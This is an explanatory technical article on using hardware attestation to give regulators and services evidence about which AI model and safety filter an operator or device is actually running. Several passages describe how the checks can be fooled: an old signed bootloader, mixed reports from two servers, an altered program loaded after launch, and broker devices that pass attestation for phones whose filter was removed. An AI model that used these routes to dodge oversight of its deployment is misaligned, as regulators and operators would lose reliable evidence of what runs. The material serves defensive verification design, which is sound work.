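# Using hardware attestation as evidence in AI governance systems

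## How a computer reports what software it started

In remote attestation, a computer signs a report with a key held in its hardware, and a distant party uses the report to establish what hardware the computer has and what software it is running. A bank can use this to refuse transactions from machines in an unknown state, and a company can use it to keep tampered laptops off its network. Such reports can also serve as evidence about AI systems.

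Suppose an operator, the party that runs the machine on which an AI system works, tells a regulator that every request goes to a particular model that an outside auditor has examined. The operator also says that the model runs on an approved type of server. A program that checks these claims without taking the operator's word cannot rely on signed logs, because the software that writes them runs on the operator's own machine. If the operator swapped the model or switched off a safety filter, the logs could still be complete and correctly signed. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) argues that the signature on such a log proves only that the log was signed with a key the software holds, not what the software was.

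### Recording each component before it runs

In attestation, code already running on the machine records a measurement of the next piece of software before handing control to it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software, data or configuration, which is a short number that changes if even one bit of the input changes. Measured boot is a start-up process that records a measurement of each component without blocking any of them.

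*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a machine with three layers: start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader, and an operating system kernel. The read-only code hashes the bootloader and stores the hash where the bootloader cannot alter it, before starting the bootloader. The bootloader then hashes the kernel and starts it, and the kernel can do the same for an application. An attacker who has altered the bootloader can make it falsify the kernel's hash, but cannot remove the altered bootloader's own hash, because the read-only code stored it before the bootloader ran.

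On most PCs and many servers these hashes go into a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip or firmware component that stores measurements and signs reports of them. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that cover start-up. It can only extend them:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which the components started. Nobody can recover the list of components from a hash, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. Whoever checks the machine repeats the calculation over the log and compares the result with the value the TPM signed. The log can be stored on an unprotected disk because an edited log won't produce the signed value.

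Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM depends on another component to supply the values it reports, so the report is only as reliable as that component. The read-only code runs first, so nothing on the machine can measure it. A component like this is called a root of trust, and anyone relying on the report has to trust that component on someone else's assurance, normally the manufacturer's.

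Some machines also have a TEE (trusted execution environment), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. A TEE can isolate one program (an enclave) or a whole guest system (a confidential virtual machine). The host's operating system cannot read or alter what runs inside, according to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), a post by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies the TPM. The reader of an attestation report therefore has to trust far less software.

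### A signed bootloader that nobody should run

Secure boot, which is different from measured boot, is a start-up process that refuses to run software without an accepted signature. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the version in ordinary PC firmware, which keeps a deny list and an allow list of certificates and hashes. The firmware first checks each start-up program against the deny list and blocks any that match. It runs the remaining programs only if they match the allow list.

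A 2026 case shows that old software can remain trusted after its flaws have been fixed in newer versions. Shim is a small bootloader that Microsoft signs so that Linux can start on PCs whose firmware trusts a Microsoft certificate. Various vendors had built products on early versions of shim and never updated them, although the shim project had fixed serious flaws. Microsoft's signature on the old copies remained valid because nobody had put them on the deny list. The security company ESET (2026) found 11 of them, all at version 0.9 or below. An attacker could bring a copy of the old shim to any PC that trusted the certificate, even one that did not use any of the affected products. ESET reported the problem in February 2026, and Microsoft revoked the bootloaders on 9 June.

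When a PC started one of these shims in May, the firmware checked the deny list and found no match, found Microsoft's certificate on the allow list, and ran the shim. Secure boot worked as designed, and its status read "enabled", as it would have with a fully patched shim, because both carry an acceptable signature.

The measurement, by contrast, differs between the two versions. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which lists what goes into each TPM register on Linux machines, assigns one register to the bootloader's code and another to secure boot's mode and certificates. The bootloader's register changes whenever someone installs a different version of the bootloader. CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass*, the public warning about the case, lists the hashes of the affected shims. A remote party with that list and the machine's log could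 have identified the vendor and version of the shim that ran. Malicious code started through the shim might have falsified later log entries, but the firmware had already recorded the shim's hash.

This kind of neglect is probably not rare. In *Signed and Dangerous*, Matrosov and Pagani compared recent firmware with a large collection of start-up modules and found that a typical firmware image trusts about 1,500 of them, and some trust more than 4,000. A flaw in any one of these modules can let an attacker bypass secure boot. Revocation is also slow. The BlackLotus malware rolled the Windows boot manager back to an older, still-signed version, and NSA reports that many devices did not have enough memory for a deny list covering all the vulnerable versions. Infected machines kept reporting secure boot as active and enforcing after it had stopped working at the bootloader stage.

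Measured boot would have recorded the old shim but still let it run, so it helps only if someone checks the record. Secure boot blocks unsigned malware even on a machine that no one is monitoring, which is why many machines use both. But a machine can have one without the other. NSA warns administrators against treating the presence of a TPM or the use of attestation as evidence that secure boot is on. A remote party that needs to know whether it is on has to request the TPM register that covers that setting.

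### From the first TPMs to GPUs

The book *Trusted Computing Platforms*, under *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, explains that the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, forerunner of the Trusted Computing Group, already distinguished two ways of starting a computer. An "authenticated boot" may end in any state but records it, while a "secure boot" stops when the machine departs from the expected sequence. The first widely deployed TPMs followed in 2003, laptops with built-in TPMs were on sale by 2006, and the current generation of the specification, TPM 2.0, dates from 2014. Processor makers meanwhile built isolation and signing into the processor itself. Intel's SGX protected single programs in enclaves, and later designs from AMD and Intel protected whole virtual machines, which the industry calls confidential computing. Nvidia brought confidential computing to GPUs, the chips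 that do most of the arithmetic in AI, with its Hopper generation. The Trusted Computing Group now describes accelerators whose encrypted link ends inside the confidential virtual machine, so data can pass between processor and accelerator without the host's operating system being able to read it.

### The roles in RFC 9334

Each of these technologies came with its own report format and terminology. In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues as RFC 9334. The architecture defines roles and the messages that pass between them, in terms general enough to fit a phone or a rack of GPUs, without prescribing a format or protocol.

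The main flow has three roles. The attester is the machine or component that reports on itself, the verifier checks the report and issues a verdict, and the relying party acts on that verdict. Two supporting roles give the verifier what it needs to check the report.

| Message | Comes from | Goes to | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Attester | Verifier | The signed report on the machine, including its measurements; a quote is evidence signed by a hardware-protected key |
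| Endorsement | Endorser, typically the manufacturer | Verifier | A signed statement about the device, its keys or its capabilities |
| Reference values | Reference value provider, typically a manufacturer | Verifier | The measurements to expect from approved software |
| Attestation result | Verifier | Relying party | The signed verdict, in a form other programs can read |

The verifier's owner sets the rules for what counts as acceptable evidence, and the relying party's owner sets the rules for what to do with the verdict. RFC 9334 keeps these rules separate because, as its introduction explains, trustworthiness is a quality of the other system, while trust is a choice someone makes about that system. Two relying parties can therefore reasonably respond differently to the same verdict.

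### One report from server to decision

One use case in RFC 9334 is a service that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to an encrypted copy, only to a machine that passes attestation. To apply this to the operator's claim about the audited model, suppose the operator's server holds an encrypted copy of the model and a key service outside the operator's control holds the key. The server is the attester and the key service is the relying party.

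When the server requests the key, the key service treats the server as non-compliant by default and requests evidence. It also passes on a fresh random number from the verifier so that the server cannot reuse an old report. The server has already measured its bootloader, its kernel and the program that will run the model. To produce the evidence, its hardware signs those measurements together with the random number.

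The key service forwards the evidence to the verifier without reading it, and the verifier checks three things. First, the signature must come from genuine hardware. The verifier confirms this using the endorsement, a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the device's public key. The matching private key exists only inside the chip. Second, the random number must be the one just issued. Third, the measurements must match the reference values. This third check fails if the server started one of the old shims and that shim is not on the verifier's list of approved bootloaders, even though Microsoft's signature on it is valid.

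If everything matches, the verifier signs an attestation result and returns it. The key service checks the signature using a verifier's key it already holds, then applies its own rules, which may well be stricter. For example, an endorsement covers every healthy device of its kind that the manufacturer has sold, but the key service may accept only the twenty servers that the operator registered. If the server meets these rules, the key service releases the key the server needs to decrypt the model.

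In what RFC 9334 calls the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier, much as an employer checks an applicant's claims with a former employer. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier, receives the attestation result, and can present it to any number of relying parties. This means less work for the verifier, but the result may be hours old when a relying party reads it.

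According to Sokolov, the decisive advantage of attestation over an operator's self-report is that it separates the roles of attester, verifier and relying party, which a self-report combines in one software stack. However, RFC 9334 expressly allows one organisation or machine to hold several of these roles. An operator that runs its own verifier and writes its own reference values can therefore issue itself favourable verdicts, each with a valid signature. Whoever designs the check has to ensure that someone other than the operator runs the verifier. They also have to ensure that the model itself is measured, which Sokolov notes not all deployments do today.

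### Where the decision takes effect

An AI governance system here means software that permits, limits or records an AI system's actions according to rules. The term often also includes laws and oversight boards, which may supply the rules but are not part of the software. Within the system, the relying party's work is split between a policy engine and an enforcement point. The policy engine is a program that applies written rules to structured input and returns a decision. The enforcement point carries out that decision, for example by blocking a tool call or withholding a key.

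In the key service, the policy engine reads the attestation result and the list of registered servers and returns "release" or "refuse", and the key store is the enforcement point. The same arrangement can govern single actions, such as a payment requested by an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. A rule might allow payments only from a machine with a favourable attestation result issued in the past hour. The policy engine evaluates the rule, and a gateway between the agent and the payment service allows or blocks the request.

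Attestation is useful only if something enforces the results. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a verifier that only logs attestations where nobody checks them has no effect on security. (Its post has the verifier grant or withhold privileges, whereas RFC 9334 gives that power to the relying party; one program may play both roles.) But enforcement also makes errors more harmful. The same post warns that a false alarm can cause hardware worth millions to be judged unfit for use, and that widespread failures can leave an entire AI supercomputer idle. A verifier can also be unreachable, which RFC 9334 lists among the ways the passport model fails. Since a relying party treats a machine as non-compliant until it receives a good verdict, a verifier outage can halt an AI system that has nothing wrong with it. The people who write the rules therefore have to decide beforehand which actions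 may continue without a verdict.

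## What server processors and GPUs measure and sign

A rule can only test what the hardware includes in its evidence. TPMs, confidential virtual machines and GPUs all report on the software present at launch. They differ most in whether software can add to the record after launch, which matters because an AI server may run for weeks and load new programs in that time.

### One register, two components

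Suppose a TPM register starts at zero and the machine then starts two components, a kernel whose measurement, or digest, is K and a driver whose digest is D. The TPM extends the register with each in turn, so that new value = H(old value ‖ digest). If the kernel starts first, the register ends at

H( H(0 ‖ K) ‖ D )

and if the driver starts first, it ends at

H( H(0 ‖ D) ‖ K )

The outer hash has different inputs in the two cases. A secure hash function practically never gives the same output for different inputs, so the final values differ even though the same two components started. The tpm2-tools command *tpm2_pcrextend* accepts several digests for one register and extends it with them from left to right, so swapping two of them produces a different value.

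Suppose the driver is malicious and its author wants to return the register to H(0 ‖ K), as if the driver had never started. The TPM has no command for removing a measurement, so the driver can only extend the register again. It would have to find a digest X for which H(current value ‖ X) equals H(0 ‖ K). Hash functions are designed to make that search infeasible, and with a 256-bit hash it would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Restarting the machine sets the register back to zero, but the start-up code then measures everything again.

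A verifier that received only the final value would have to look it up in a list of acceptable values, which grows quickly as components are added. If a machine starts ten components in a fixed order and each has three approved versions, the list has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 values. With the event log, the verifier can look up each component separately, so it needs only the thirty approved digests. When a machine fails the check, the log also shows which component was unexpected.

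The log usually has a description next to each digest, such as a file name or a version. Repeating the calculation confirms the digests and their order, but not necessarily the descriptions. An attacker could relabel a vulnerable bootloader as the patched version without changing its digest, and the calculation would still give the same result. The verifier therefore has to identify each component by its digest.

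### What a TPM quote contains

To get a quote, a program on the machine tells the TPM which signing key to use and which registers to include. It also supplies data that the tutorial *TPM2_Quote* calls qualifyingData, normally a random number from the verifier. The TPM hashes the values of the selected registers together and signs a structure containing that hash and the supplied data.

The quote contains a hash of the register values, not the values themselves. The machine sends the values separately, along with the event log, and neither is signed. The verifier repeats the extensions recorded in the log and checks that they produce the register values it received. It then hashes those values, compares the result with the hash in the quote, and checks the TPM's signature. Changing a digest, the order of the digests or a register value makes one of these checks fail.

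The program that requests the quote also chooses which registers it covers. A quote that covers only the kernel's register is valid but gives no information about the bootloader or secure boot. A verifier therefore has to check which registers the quote covers as well as the signature.

### AMD SEV-SNP

A TPM in a cloud server reports on the host, including the cloud provider's software. A confidential virtual machine has its own evidence. The processor's firmware measures the virtual machine's first memory pages as the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, loads them.

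AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives the calculation for AMD's version, SEV-SNP. The firmware starts with a digest of zero and updates it for every 4 KB of memory. Leaving out a few housekeeping fields, the update is

new digest = SHA-384( old digest ‖ hash of the page's contents ‖ page type ‖ permissions ‖ address )

This is the TPM's operation with more inputs. Because the inputs include the address, a hypervisor that loads the right pages in the wrong places gets a different digest. The hypervisor may also mark a page as unmeasured, in which case the firmware uses zeros in place of the hash of the page's contents. When loading is complete, the firmware stores the final digest as the guest's launch measurement, and every later report contains it in the MEASUREMENT field.

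A verifier has to check the report's POLICY field as well as compare MEASUREMENT with the expected value. POLICY records, among other things, whether the guest permits debugging. If it does, the host can have the firmware decrypt the guest's memory. The launch digest does not include the policy, so two guests can have the same MEASUREMENT even though the host can read the memory of one of them.

The guest can request a report at any time and supply 512 bits, which the firmware copies into the REPORT_DATA field without interpreting them. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the company's product Contrast, for example, fills this field with a digest of the relying party's random number and the guest's public key for encrypted connections. A valid signature shows that the 512 bits came from the guest that the report describes. The hypervisor sets another field, HOST_DATA,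 at launch, and its value stays the same in all of the guest's reports. The report has no register that the guest can extend while it runs.

The firmware signs the report with one of two keys, the VCEK or the VLEK. The VCEK derives from a secret unique to the chip and changes with the firmware version. The VLEK derives from a secret that AMD keeps for each cloud provider, so a VLEK signature identifies the provider and not the individual chip. The signature alone therefore can't satisfy a rule like the key service's, which accepts only twenty registered servers. The report's CHIP_ID field could identify the server, but it may contain only zeros. The hypervisor can also disable the VCEK, in which case the firmware puts zeros in place of a signature. A verifier has to reject such a report, even if its measurements look correct.

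### Intel TDX

Intel calls its confidential virtual machines trust domains, and each has five main measurement registers. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), one of them, MRTD, is read-only and holds the measurement of the guest's initial contents. Guest software can extend the other four, RTMR0 to RTMR3, at run time. When it writes a new digest to one, the hardware combines that digest with the old value.

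Software uses these registers partly by convention. Secret Network, which offers confidential virtual machines called SecretVM, lists the firmware's hash under MRTD and firmware settings under RTMR0. The kernel and its start-up options usually go into the run-time registers too, because the firmware loads them only after the launch measurement is complete. On AMD processors, by contrast, Secret Network describes a single MEASUREMENT that covers the firmware, kernel, file systems and application configuration. A rule written for AMD that checks only the launch measurement would therefore miss the kernel if applied unchanged to TDX.

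The run-time registers are hard to interpret for the same reason as a TPM's, and Intel's interface specification for TDX guests (Intel, 2023) includes an event log that follows the Trusted Computing Group's model.

enclaive's *Attestation Report* describes a two-stage process. The machine first records the guest's measurements in a local report, then derives from it a quote that outsiders can verify. Only the same machine can check the local report. An SGX enclave on that machine checks it and signs the quote, which includes 64 bytes supplied by the guest in a field called REPORTDATA.

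The quote also covers the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the guest from the host. A draft standard, IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), defines separate named claims for the measurement of the module, the measurement of its signer, MRTD and the run-time registers, so a rule can test each one separately. The module needs its own check because Intel (2025) provides for updating it while guests are running. AMD's firmware also allows live updates, and AMD's report gives both the firmware version at launch and the current one.

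### AWS Nitro Enclaves

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers split an enclave off from an ordinary rented virtual machine, called the parent instance. The Nitro Hypervisor isolates the enclave and produces the evidence about it, which AWS calls an attestation document.

AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six registers. PCR0 covers the enclave's image file, PCR1 the kernel and start-up data, PCR2 the application, and PCR8 the certificate that signed the image. PCR3 identifies the parent instance's access role and PCR4 its instance ID, so a rule can require a particular program on a particular machine. In an example from AWS that anyone can reproduce, PCR4 for the instance i-1234567890abcdef0 is the SHA-384 hash of 48 zero bytes followed by the text of the ID, and it begins 08f996b5. The zeros are the register's starting value, so this is the extend operation again, with the text in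 place of a digest. If an enclave is started in debug mode, all the registers in its attestation documents are zero.

The attestation document has room for 32 registers and includes every register locked when it is generated, according to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*. Software in the enclave can extend the registers left free at launch, then lock them so that they appear in the document and can't be extended further. The caller can include a public key, a random number and other data, up to 1,024 bytes each. The hypervisor signs the document with a key whose certificate chains back to AWS's root certificate and is valid for three hours.

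Unlike Intel and AMD, AWS both operates the machines and signs the evidence about them. This can work well when a regulator wants to check AWS's customer, but it is much weaker when the regulator wants to check AWS. Customers who rely on AWS's evidence for whole virtual machines also have to trust the company for the earliest part of start-up. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that PCR0 and PCR1, which normally measure the earliest boot code, always hold constant values so that AWS can update that code safely.

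### NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

Most of an AI model's computation runs on GPUs, outside the processor that protects the virtual machine. In a 2026 post on confidential inference, NVIDIA describes a private signing key that it fuses into each GPU at manufacture and that no software, firmware or host can read. The GPU signs a hardware report on its own firmware and configuration, and NVIDIA's attestation service compares the report with a manifest of known-good values. NVIDIA mentions no GPU register that software could extend with a measurement of a program or model. A verifier has to use the processor's evidence to check the model program itself.

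| Platform | Measured at launch | Added at run time | Caller's data | Signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | The guest's initial memory (MRTD) | Four registers that guest software can extend (RTMR0–3) | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | A key held by an SGX enclave on the same machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The guest's initial memory (MEASUREMENT) | No register | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes | VCEK, unique to the chip, or VLEK, specific to the cloud provider |
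| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Image, kernel, application, parent instance and image-signing certificate (PCR0–4, PCR8) | Free registers, which the enclave extends and then locks | Public key, random number and other data, up to 1,024 bytes each | A short-lived key certified by AWS |
| NVIDIA GPU | The GPU's firmware and configuration | No register for programs or models | A random number | A key fused into the GPU at manufacture |

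### Nine reports from one server

A server with one confidential virtual machine and eight GPUs produces at least nine signed reports. The processor does not measure the GPUs' firmware, so it cannot report on it, and each GPU has its own key. The verifier has to trace the processor's signature back to AMD or Intel and the GPUs' signatures back to NVIDIA. If the host may move an AMD virtual machine between servers, that virtual machine depends on a migration agent, which is also a confidential virtual machine. AMD advises verifiers to check the agent's report too.

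Nine valid signatures do not show that the nine chips work together. Suppose an operator has two servers. Server A has a properly protected processor, but its GPUs run with protection switched off. Server B's processor and GPUs are all properly protected. When the verifier sends a fresh random number to A, the operator has A's processor and B's GPUs sign it, then submits their reports as one set. Every report is genuine and recent, but A's model runs on unprotected GPUs that do not appear in the evidence.

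The caller's data fields offer a way to close this gap. The guest collects the GPU reports first and then requests its own report, with a digest such as

REPORT_DATA = H( verifier's random number ‖ guest's public key ‖ GPU report 1 ‖ … ‖ GPU report 8 )

The verifier repeats the calculation on the reports it received. The operator can no longer swap in a different GPU report, because the processor's signature covers all eight. Secret Network uses a simpler link in SecretVM. It puts the fingerprint of the guest's connection certificate and the random number from the GPU attestation into the processor's report.

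Either link shows only that the guest's software accepted these GPU reports. If that software accepts whatever the host sends, the operator can supply B's reports and the signature will cover them. The guest must also set up an encrypted session with each GPU and confirm that the same GPU signed the report. It should reject any GPU that fails this check, and confirm that the eight reports come from eight different devices. Software inside the guest runs these checks, so the verifier can rely on them only if the guest's measurements match a program known to perform them.

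NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference design for AI data centres that includes such a combined check. An agent inside the virtual machine gathers the evidence and sends it to a key broker, which releases the key to the encrypted model only after the check succeeds. The design does not protect against bugs in the application or prevent an operator from shutting the machine down, and applications have to secure their own network connections.

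### What protection costs in speed

Attestation itself adds little overhead during normal operation because it typically happens once, before the machine receives any secrets. Encryption between the processor and GPU causes a continuing slowdown. According to NVIDIA, the larger part of this slowdown for inference (running a trained model) is often a fixed delay each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work, so many small pieces add more delay than a few large ones. Data transfers to the GPU are also slower.

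NVIDIA advertises that protected inference reaches up to 98% of unprotected performance. The company measured a 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on a server with its B300 GPUs and Intel TDX, using prompts of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Across the fourteen combinations tested, protection reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average loss of about 5% for the shorter prompts and about 3% for the longer ones. An operator planning capacity would do better to allow for the 7.5% loss, which occurred with the shorter prompts and 128 simultaneous requests.

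These are the vendor's own measurements, for one model on one kind of server, and the set-up was favourable in some respects. The software included recent changes to two inference packages that reduce the slowdown from protection, so an operator with older versions may lose more speed. The unprotected baseline ran in a virtual machine, so the figures exclude any slowdown from moving off bare hardware. The baseline also ran without an optional memory feature of the inference software, and a fully tuned unprotected server might be further ahead. NVIDIA lists the delay before the first token as a metric but gives no figures for it in its results table. Even so, if losses are similar elsewhere, speed is a weak reason for refusing to run a model on protected hardware.

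### Same launch, different program

Suppose two servers start from the same image, so the launch measurements of their software are identical. An hour later, one loads the approved program for running the model, and the other loads a version with the safety filter removed. Both then produce fresh evidence.

None of the launch fields shows the difference. MRTD, MEASUREMENT and Nitro's PCR0, PCR1, PCR2 and PCR8 are the same on both servers because they describe the software the guests started with. Nitro's PCR4 differs because it is a hash of the parent's instance ID, so it gives no information about the program. The GPU reports also match because the GPU firmware has not changed. The difference between the programs can appear only in a run-time register, which is one of RTMR0–3 on TDX, a free register on Nitro, or a TPM register where the machine has one.

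These registers change only if software extends them. The loader, the part of the launch image that starts other programs, has to hash each program and extend a register with the hash before running the program. Identical launch measurements mean that both servers have the same loader, so either both record what they load or neither does. If the loader records each program, the altered program can extend the register further but cannot restore the value that the approved program would have produced.

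If the program is a Python script, a loader that hashes only executable files records the Python interpreter but not the script. The interpreter is identical on both servers, so the register has the same value whether or not the script includes the filter.

An AMD guest's loader could put the program's digest in REPORT_DATA. But REPORT_DATA can differ in every report and doesn't accumulate earlier values, so an altered program that gained control of the guest could request a new report containing the approved program's digest. AMD's privilege levels can prevent this. A guest can have four levels, with 0 the most privileged, and software cannot obtain a report marked with a more privileged level than its own. If the loader runs at level 0 and everything else runs at less privileged levels, a verifier that accepts only level-0 reports can confirm that the digest came from the loader.

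A key service that checks each server only once, at start-up, finds nothing wrong with either server, because the altered program has not loaded yet. The service would need new evidence after the program loads, or a launch image that can run only one permitted program. Such an image could, for example, contain that program's digest and refuse to load any other program. The verifier can then determine from the launch measurement alone which program the server can load.

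Even with a closed image, an attacker who exploits a bug in the approved program can insert code directly into its memory without going through the loader. Nothing hashes that code, so it does not appear in the measurements of any platform in the table.

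## What phones and personal computers can report

A server's operator usually chooses the hardware and can build a launch image to pass attestation. Phones and laptops come with an operating system, and the platform companies decide what an outside service can find out about the device. For example, a company's AI model might run on its customers' devices, with a safety filter that checks each answer before the customer sees it. The company's server supplies extra features, such as web search, and should offer them only to devices with the approved filter. The customer owns the device and may want to remove the filter.

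How much the company can learn depends on the platform. A PC with a TPM sends raw measurements, which the company must interpret. Google Play sends a summary verdict. Apple confirms only that a key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device. Android also has a lower-level mechanism, Key Attestation, which provides a proof about a key along with some of the underlying data.

### Android Key Attestation

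The app requests a new key pair from the phone's secure hardware and sends it a random challenge from the company's server. The phone returns a certificate for the new key, with an extension that describes the phone. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, the extension shows the bootloader's lock status, the security patch level, and the result of Verified Boot, Android's version of secure boot. It also contains a digest of all the data that Verified Boot protects.

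Verified Boot has four possible results. Green means the whole operating system passed verification with the manufacturer's key, and yellow means it passed with a key the owner installed. Orange means the bootloader is unlocked, so anyone holding the phone can change the system freely. Red means verification failed.

The extension also names the app that may use the key, with its version and a digest of the developer's signing certificate. Android supplies this information, not the secure hardware, so the company can rely on it only if the phone's bootloader is locked and its verified boot state is green.

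If the filter is part of version 42 of the app, the company can require a phone with a locked bootloader, a green boot state and a recent security patch, and an app with the right signing certificate and version number. Android checks the developer's signature when it installs an app, so the customer can't alter the filter and keep the same certificate. The server also has to check every signature in the certificate chain, look for revoked keys and confirm that the chain ends at Google's root key, as described in Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*.

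No field in the extension covers a model or filter that the app downloads after installation. The extension describes the phone at the moment it created the key, so the company needs a new key and a new challenge to get a current report. If an attacker takes over Android through a bug while it is running, the boot result stays green, but what Android reports about the app may be false.

### Google Play's verdicts

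With the Play Integrity API, Google evaluates the evidence and gives the company's server a set of labels. Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines three main labels for phones:

| Label | Requirement on Android 13 or later |
|---|---|
| MEETS_BASIC_INTEGRITY | An attestation key that traces back to Google; the bootloader may be unlocked |
| MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY | A certified device with a locked bootloader and a manufacturer's certified version of Android |
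| MEETS_STRONG_INTEGRITY | The same, plus security updates within the past year for every part of the system |

A separate label, PLAY_RECOGNIZED, means that the app and its certificate match a version that Google Play distributed. The verdict includes the version number, so the company can again require version 42. Using the verdict takes much less work than interpreting certificates, but the company can't see which build of Android the phone runs or apply its own stricter test to the underlying evidence.

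The signals behind a verdict can also change. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes hardware-backed signals as required for every label, but allows Play to issue temporary verdicts from other signals when hardware-backed ones are unavailable. Google's documentation lists no label that identifies a verdict as temporary.

Outsiders would have trouble checking Play Integrity verdicts later. The German interior ministry notes in technical guidance that the key for verifying a verdict comes from the developer's Google Play account and has no certificate chain to a trusted root. An auditor would therefore have to get the key from the company under audit or from Google.

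### Apple's App Attest

App Attest creates a key in the Secure Enclave, the security processor in Apple devices. An Apple server checks data about the device and returns a signed attestation, which the app forwards to the company. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists the checks the company then makes. The attestation must contain the company's challenge and a hash of the app's identifier. Since iOS 27, it also gives the app's version and its launch category, which distinguishes, for example, an App Store copy from a test copy. The listed checks do not cover the iOS version, the patch level or a measurement of the app's files.

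A Mac's owner can turn off protections that are always on in an iPhone. App Attest has been available on Macs since macOS 27, but there the company must also check that the key's access policy matches a fixed value. That value stands for full security mode and System Integrity Protection, which blocks changes to system files.

The app can then use the key to sign individual requests, in what Apple calls assertions. The key signs

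SHA-256( authenticator data ‖ SHA-256( client data ) )

The authenticator data identifies the app and includes a counter that must increase with each assertion. The client data is the request, so the app could hash its downloaded filter and include the digest there. An Android app could sign the digest with its attested key or bind it to a Play verdict through the request hash. In each case, the signature shows that the app reported this digest, but the company has to trust the app's code to have hashed the filter it actually uses.

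App Attest can confirm that version 42 of an app is running, but an auditor still has to rely on the developer's account of which model and filter that version contains. iOS 27 lets developers add models from third-party packages, and NowSecure's *iOS 27 Security* (2026) warns that outsiders may be unable to audit the weights, training data or behaviour of such models.

In Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), an engineer acknowledges that a compromised device can still pass attestation and act as a broker for modified apps on other devices. When a developer asked how this was possible in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, an Apple engineer confirmed that a second device can't sign with the first device's key. The broker therefore has to sign each request for the other devices. A customer without the filter could reach the company's server this way, and each assertion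 would look valid.

As a countermeasure, Apple counts the keys that a device has attested for the app over the past 30 days. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* notes that reinstalling the app or restoring a backup also raises the count. A high count is therefore a reason to investigate. A broker that reuses a single key may not raise the count.

### TPMs in Windows and Linux PCs

The company can use a PC's TPM quote and event log to check the firmware components, the bootloader and the secure boot settings against any criteria it chooses. On Windows, the log can show that the PC started an unmodified Windows kernel with secure boot on. But the log ends before ordinary applications run, so it doesn't include the model program or its filter.

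Linux can record more through an optional part of the kernel, the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files as programs run or read them and extends a TPM register with the results. With suitable settings, it could record the model and the filter themselves. The company would then need reference values for every other program that could interfere with them, on a system that the owner may have assembled from thousands of packages. The owner could also use an ordinary debugger to change the filter in memory, and the log would show only that the debugger had run.

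An enclave for single applications would suit this task better, because it could protect the filter even from the owner's operating system. Consumer processors have largely lost this option. Intel dropped SGX from its Core processors with the 11th and 12th generations but kept it in its Xeon server processors. AMD's SEV-SNP is a server feature that protects whole virtual machines. Apple's Secure Enclave and the secure environments in most Android phones hold keys and run the manufacturer's code, but ordinary app developers can't load their own programs into them. Windows 11 does offer enclaves isolated by Microsoft's hypervisor. These could protect a small filter, but not a model running on the PC's graphics chip.

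| Mechanism | What the company receives | Support for the filter claim | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android Key Attestation | Boot result, patch levels, app version and signing certificate | A filter inside the installed app | Downloaded files; attacks on the running system |
| Play Integrity | Google's verdict on the device and app | A filter inside a version that Google Play distributed | Evidence that only Google has seen |
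| App Attest | Proof of a key in a genuine app, with its version | A filter inside a known version | No account of iOS itself; brokers |
| TPM on Windows | Measurements of start-up software | None directly | Ordinary applications |
| TPM on Linux, with file measurement | Measurements of start-up software and files | The filter and model files | Changes in memory; too many legitimate files |

On a phone, the company can get reasonable evidence that the approved app is installed and infer from this that the filter is present. The TPM in an ordinary Windows PC doesn't provide even this evidence about the app.

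### New Secure Boot certificates in 2026

Raw measurements have another disadvantage, which is that they change when the owner does nothing wrong. Windows PCs have carried the same Microsoft certificates for secure boot since Windows 8, and these began to expire in June 2026. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives the dates and the replacements:

| 2011 certificate | Expiry in 2026 | 2023 replacement | What it signs |
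|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA | Updates to the allow and deny lists |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Microsoft UEFI CA and Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA | Other companies' bootloaders and the firmware of add-in cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | Windows UEFI CA | The Windows bootloader |

*Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (Help Net Security, February 2026) reported that Microsoft had begun installing the new certificates through monthly Windows updates. Some PCs also needed new firmware from their manufacturer. A PC that misses the change still starts and receives ordinary updates, but it can no longer receive new deny lists or fixes for the Windows bootloader. If Microsoft revokes more bootloaders, as it did with the old copies of shim, such a PC will still accept them,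 and its firmware will still report secure boot as enabled.

The PC's measurements do not change when the old certificates expire, because its certificates and software stay the same. They change when the new certificates are installed, because TPM register 7 covers the secure boot setting, the lists of keys and certificates, and the certificate that approved each start-up program, and a new entry in any list changes the register's value.

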